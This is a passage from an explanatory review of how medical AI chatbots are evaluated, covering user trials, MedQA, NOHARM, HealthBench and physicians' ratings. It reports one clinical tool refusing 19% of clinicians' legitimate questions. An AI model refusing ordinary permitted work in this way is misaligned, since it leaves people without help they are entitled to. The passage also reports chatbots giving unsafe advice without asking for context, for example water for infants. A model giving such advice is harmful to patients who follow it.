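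Participants often failed to use even good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A doctor would normally explain why one possibility is more likely or more urgent than another. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each kind of error is, but these averages cover the whole trial.

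### Predicting the trial's results

The team then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. For the first, they gave the same three models 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, with five worked examples in the prompt. If exam knowledge carries over to users, people using a model that does well on the pneumonia questions should also do well on the pneumonia scenario.

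Models' MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' success. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than its users' success in naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their success in choosing a disposition (the level of care to seek). In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

Noise could have hidden a real correlation, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage). With six questions, a single answer changes the score by 17 points. There were also only three models, so the comparison relies mostly on differences between scenarios. The result is good evidence that a high MedQA score on a topic does not guarantee useful help with it, but it cannot show whether people would get better help from a model with a higher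 overall score.

For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient without medical knowledge. Developers like this method because it produces realistic-looking conversations without the cost of recruiting people. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

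The simulated patients' average scores were only weakly related to those of real users. If the two had matched, a line fitted through the scores would have had a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions and zero or slightly negative for conditions. A model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and writes clearly, so it probably leaves out less than a person would.

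Another limit of the trial is that the scenarios were invented, so participants had no pain or fear to make them persist with a question. Someone who is actually ill might describe the symptoms better than a person reading about them, or might panic and describe them worse. All ten conditions were fairly familiar, which may have helped people using a search engine. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might produce better questions or clearer explanations of its advice. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate how much today's chatbots help patients.

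### Lower scores on practical tests

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested practice and 3 tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on USMLE-style knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on practical ones. They conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

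The figures better support calling exam scores an insufficient predictor of good advice than a misleading one. The paper does not pool the results or convert them to a common scale, because the benchmarks measured different things. The range of scores on practical benchmarks includes the share of diagnoses a model got right on one benchmark, the share of tasks it completed on another, and the share of points it earned on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health conversations. A score of 60% on HealthBench does not mean that 40% of the advice was wrong.

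Even on a common scale, a gap between exam and practical scores would not show whether one predicts the other. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and 40%, 50% and 60% on a practical test. Each model scores 30 points lower on the practical test, but the exam predicts the practical scores perfectly. If the practical scores were instead 90%, 70% and 80%, the two averages would be equal, but the exam would rank the models in the wrong order. To test prediction, researchers need both scores for the same set of models, but Gong and colleagues compared ranges.

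They do cite a more closely matched comparison, from work with simulated conversations. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on traditional case vignettes to 62.7% when the model received the information over several turns of dialogue. This is better evidence that dialogue makes diagnosis harder for a model, but it is still a difference between averages.

### NOHARM and the correlation with benchmark scores

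*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of comparison missing from Gong and colleagues. Its benchmark uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten reworded or altered versions of each. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A model loses marks for recommending a harmful action (an error of commission) or leaving out an important action (an error of omission), and severe errors count most.

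In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the infusion more slowly, after giving her drugs to prevent a reaction.

Among 28 models, the worst gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 22.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect omissions, since the candidate picks one option and never has to write a complete plan. But every model's advice had less potential for harm than a plan that only reassured the patient and took no action.

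Wu and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on general-intelligence and medical-knowledge benchmarks, using R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. The median R² was 0.62 for the overall NOHARM score and 0.53 for the rate of severe errors, which are fairly strong relationships (correlations of about 0.79 and 0.73). Among the top half of models, however, the medians fell to 0.20 and 0.09.

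Some of that fall is expected, because correlations weaken when researchers compare only models with similar scores. Even so, someone choosing between two leading models can learn little from their benchmark scores about which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The medians cover several benchmarks, so MedQA's own correlation may be higher or lower.

This is the best support for the reply that knowledge is necessary, and it also shows the limits of such scores. However, the NOHARM questions came from doctors, who knew which symptoms to report, so a model that does well on them could still fail with the participants in the Oxford trial.

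### Doctors using a model

*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4. According to Gong and colleagues, access did not significantly improve the physicians' clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did better at diagnosis. This early result was disappointing because doctors should be better placed than the public to describe a case and judge the reply.

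A later trial with a stronger model found a benefit. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 general physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each. On two cases they could not use AI, on two they could consult GPT-5.4, and on two they could use any resource, including commercial medical AI. They scored significantly higher in both AI conditions than without AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models alone.

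Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The researchers built the list of possible actions from good and bad recommendations by eight AI models, so a sensible step that only a physician thought of might earn no points. But the chat records suggest the same problem as in Oxford. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did alone, so their own recommendations also had value.

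Following the model more often would not be safe either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. When recruiting them, the researchers did not say that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they should not have. The model was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the study, but no one could have predicted from that figure alone how physicians would handle the questions it got wrong.

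## Grading open-ended answers with HealthBench and physicians

Trials with human users are slow, and newer models were already in use when the Oxford team published its results. Grading answers that a model writes in its own words is quicker. Such tests also lack the answer options that help models on exams, and they can include the vague questions patients ask. OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025.

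### How HealthBench works

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations about health, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each ends with a message from a patient or health professional, and the model writes the next reply.

Each HealthBench conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians, instead of the single correct option of an exam question. The roughly 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation, cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the reply follows the user's instructions. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things a reply should not contain.

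Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby feels hot and asks how to bring the fever down. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises emergency care for a temperature of 38°C or more at this age | +10 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +4 |
| Advises against fever medicine until a doctor has seen the baby | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
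| Suggests giving the baby water | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points, which is 20 here. A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language but also suggests giving water, which can be fatal to young infants, earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points, or 25%. Without the water suggestion, it would score 65%.

Grading one model on the full set takes about 48,000 judgements, so OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader. When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of physicians, the model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable argument for letting GPT-4.1 apply a rubric, but it does not show that the rubric contains the right criteria. And if physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, a grader can match that level of agreement and still make many debatable decisions.

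### Models and physicians on HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on HealthBench, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 at 52%. GPT-4o scored 32%, although it had done well on MedQA. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, OpenAI reported 31.6% for o3 and 0.0% for GPT-4o. Models' scores therefore varied much more on HealthBench than on MedQA.

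OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies. In the first round, which used models from September 2024, physicians who edited a model's reply could improve it, while those who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' replies.

OpenAI acknowledges that doctors do not normally answer medical questions the way a chatbot does. A doctor might write three sentences and leave the rest for the appointment, missing rubric criteria that a long, thorough message would meet. The comparison is evidence that the models write fuller replies by the rubrics' standards, but weak evidence about whether models or doctors would treat the patient better.

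### Objections to the benchmark

OpenAI built the test, supplied the grader and sells some of the models that score highest on it. In the comparison with physicians, GPT-4.1 graded its own replies. The fullest objection to this arrangement is in the *Peer Review File* for a *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), where one reviewer called it an "unavoidable epistemic circularity". Even if a model has never seen the questions, its developer may have trained it towards the same idea of a good answer that shaped the rubrics. The reviewer thought this would matter most for subjective qualities such as tone and how answers express uncertainty.

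The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI answered the same criticism of a later version of the benchmark by pointing out that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM, and that the data are open. Open data let other researchers repeat the test with a different grader, but they also make contamination more likely.

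HealthBench would have a second weakness even if a neutral party ran it. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, object that it penalises unsafe advice only if a physician listed that advice beforehand. Honey can give infants botulism, but if the reply to the parent recommended it instead of water, the reply would keep its 65% because the invented rubric does not mention honey. Since there are endless ways to give bad advice, they conclude that the benchmark misses the vast majority of safety problems. Their argument is stronger for harmful additions than for omissions, because physicians can list beforehand what a safe reply must include. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so a rubric may catch more of the danger than Draelos and colleagues suggest.

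Adding up points can also hide the most serious mistakes. With the invented rubric, a reply that never mentions emergency care can still score 50% by meeting the other three positive criteria. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends capping the total score of any response that fails a critical safety criterion. It cites an experiment by Ismail and colleagues with five deliberately difficult scenarios and 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety, though five scenarios are too few to give a general failure rate.

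HealthBench also stops after one reply. If a model asks a good follow-up question, nobody answers it, and no user has to understand the advice or act on it. Much of the accuracy in the Oxford trial disappeared at these steps. For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes longer tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. Those tests measure whether each reply complies with the company's safety policies, not what a person does next. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were also a poor guide to real ones.

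### Physicians judging answers to patients' questions

Draelos and colleagues had physicians read answers without a rubric, so they could object to anything in them. The answers were to 222 questions that patients might type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The team took 91 from a Google dataset and collected the other 131 in a similar way. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and the care of children. All asked for advice about diagnosis or treatment, which the team considered riskier than requests for general information.

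Between September and December 2024, the researchers entered each question into the public websites of four chatbots, with no further instructions, and collected 888 answers. Fifteen physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer was "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and "unsafe" if following some part of it could harm the patient.

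The physicians judged 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers problematic, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama (mostly version 3.1). Claude also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 5.0%. Llama's rate was 13.1% and GPT-4o's was 13.5%, both significantly higher than Claude's. Gemini's rate fell in between and did not differ significantly from any of the others.

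The most common fault was that the chatbots nearly always answered without first asking for details that the right advice depended on, such as a patient's age or stage of pregnancy. Several answers recommended water for a child without checking whether the child was a young infant. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal. GPT-4o listed signs of heartburn in a way that might reassure someone having a heart attack.

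Only one physician judged each question, so some ratings may reflect individual opinion. The study also did not collect physicians' own answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient and can see the medical record, but the team did not measure this. The percentages do not apply to all health questions, since the team chose a risky kind and submitted them without details a user might add. The paper's estimate of more than two million unsafe answers a month, which is 5% of 43 million questions, is therefore very rough.

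OpenAI later compared a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with physicians in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses from models and physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, higher than the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context, the main fault in the 2024 chatbots. This suggests improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and better average ratings do not show how many answers remain unsafe.

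### General models against clinical tools

Vishwanath and colleagues used an exam, HealthBench and physicians' ratings in the same study, so their results show whether the three measures agree. They compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). Both products are built on language models and draw on medical literature.

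The first version of the paper used 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the only HealthBench grader. After the reviewers objected, the authors replaced GPT-4.1 with the majority verdict of three models. These were the same three general models being tested, so the reviewer who had complained of circularity was only partly satisfied.

The more important addition was a set of 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal GPT chatbot. These questions had never been public, so contamination is unlikely to explain the results. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced it. The team also included the AI summaries that appear in Google searches.

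Physicians could add a note to an answer, and the researchers later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of error. The table gives the average rating and the number of notes for two of these error types.

| System | Average rating (out of 4) | Notes on safety-critical omissions | Notes on disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 4 | 1 |
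| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 3 | 1 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements were by a single point, and each average is based on about 300 sets of ratings, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one score.

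The study concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge, because it scored lowest on clarity. The notes only partly support this, since they mention safety-critical omissions almost as often as poor organisation. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

The companies disputed the findings. As Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous reference standard for correct answers. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general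 models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

Two features of the test may have favoured the general models, even though the systems' names were hidden. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot, so the questions may suit that kind of system. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them in an overall ranking.

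The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports that Gemini had scored 97.4% on MedQA and GPT-5.2 94.2%, while the clinical tools scored around 89%. The twelve physicians also preferred the general models, which modestly supports using exam scores to choose between the two kinds of system. The support is modest because this agreement amounts to little more than one comparison, between general models and clinical tools. The general models may also have won for different reasons, perhaps medical knowledge on the exam and clearer writing with the physicians.

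The measures are less useful for choosing among the leading models. Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.2 on MedQA, but GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench, and the physicians' ratings of the three general models did not differ significantly. Physicians flagged harmful content and invented facts at rates that did not differ significantly between any of the systems, despite the gap on MedQA. With 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare errors, and a flag for harmful content may not cover dangerous omissions.

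In the second round of review, the authors agreed that the physicians' ratings were their main evidence and that HealthBench was supplementary. But the physicians rated answers given to clinicians, who can recognise some mistakes, and nobody tracked the patients' outcomes.

### HealthBench Professional and newer models

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States. The benchmark covers consultations, medical documentation and research. About a third of its examples come from doctors who looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

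Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, scored 43.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical sources. Most of its 15-point lead over physicians therefore came with the clinical version, and The Decoder says it is unclear how much of this extra gain reflects the way OpenAI built the benchmark. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. But examples chosen to expose the models' weaknesses should have favoured the physicians, if anyone.

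Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations, and OpenAI says they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That is consistent with a score of 59, because a response can lose many rubric points for being incomplete or poorly suited to the reader without being dangerous.

It can also gain points simply by being longer, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a response loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and a shorter response gains points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The system card, published in September 2026 and corrected later that month, gives these adjusted scores:

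| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, and leading models now meet nearly all of them. Scores on the original HealthBench have also almost stopped rising. Before adjustment for length, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, slightly below the 59.8 that OpenAI reported for o3 in 2025. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the test since then.

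OpenAI believes that the best models are close to a "noise ceiling" on the original HealthBench, where differences in score come mostly from inconsistent grading or debatable criteria rather than the quality of the answers. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead because, it says, gains there have better predicted gains on other tests. Outsiders cannot check this claim because those tests are internal to OpenAI.
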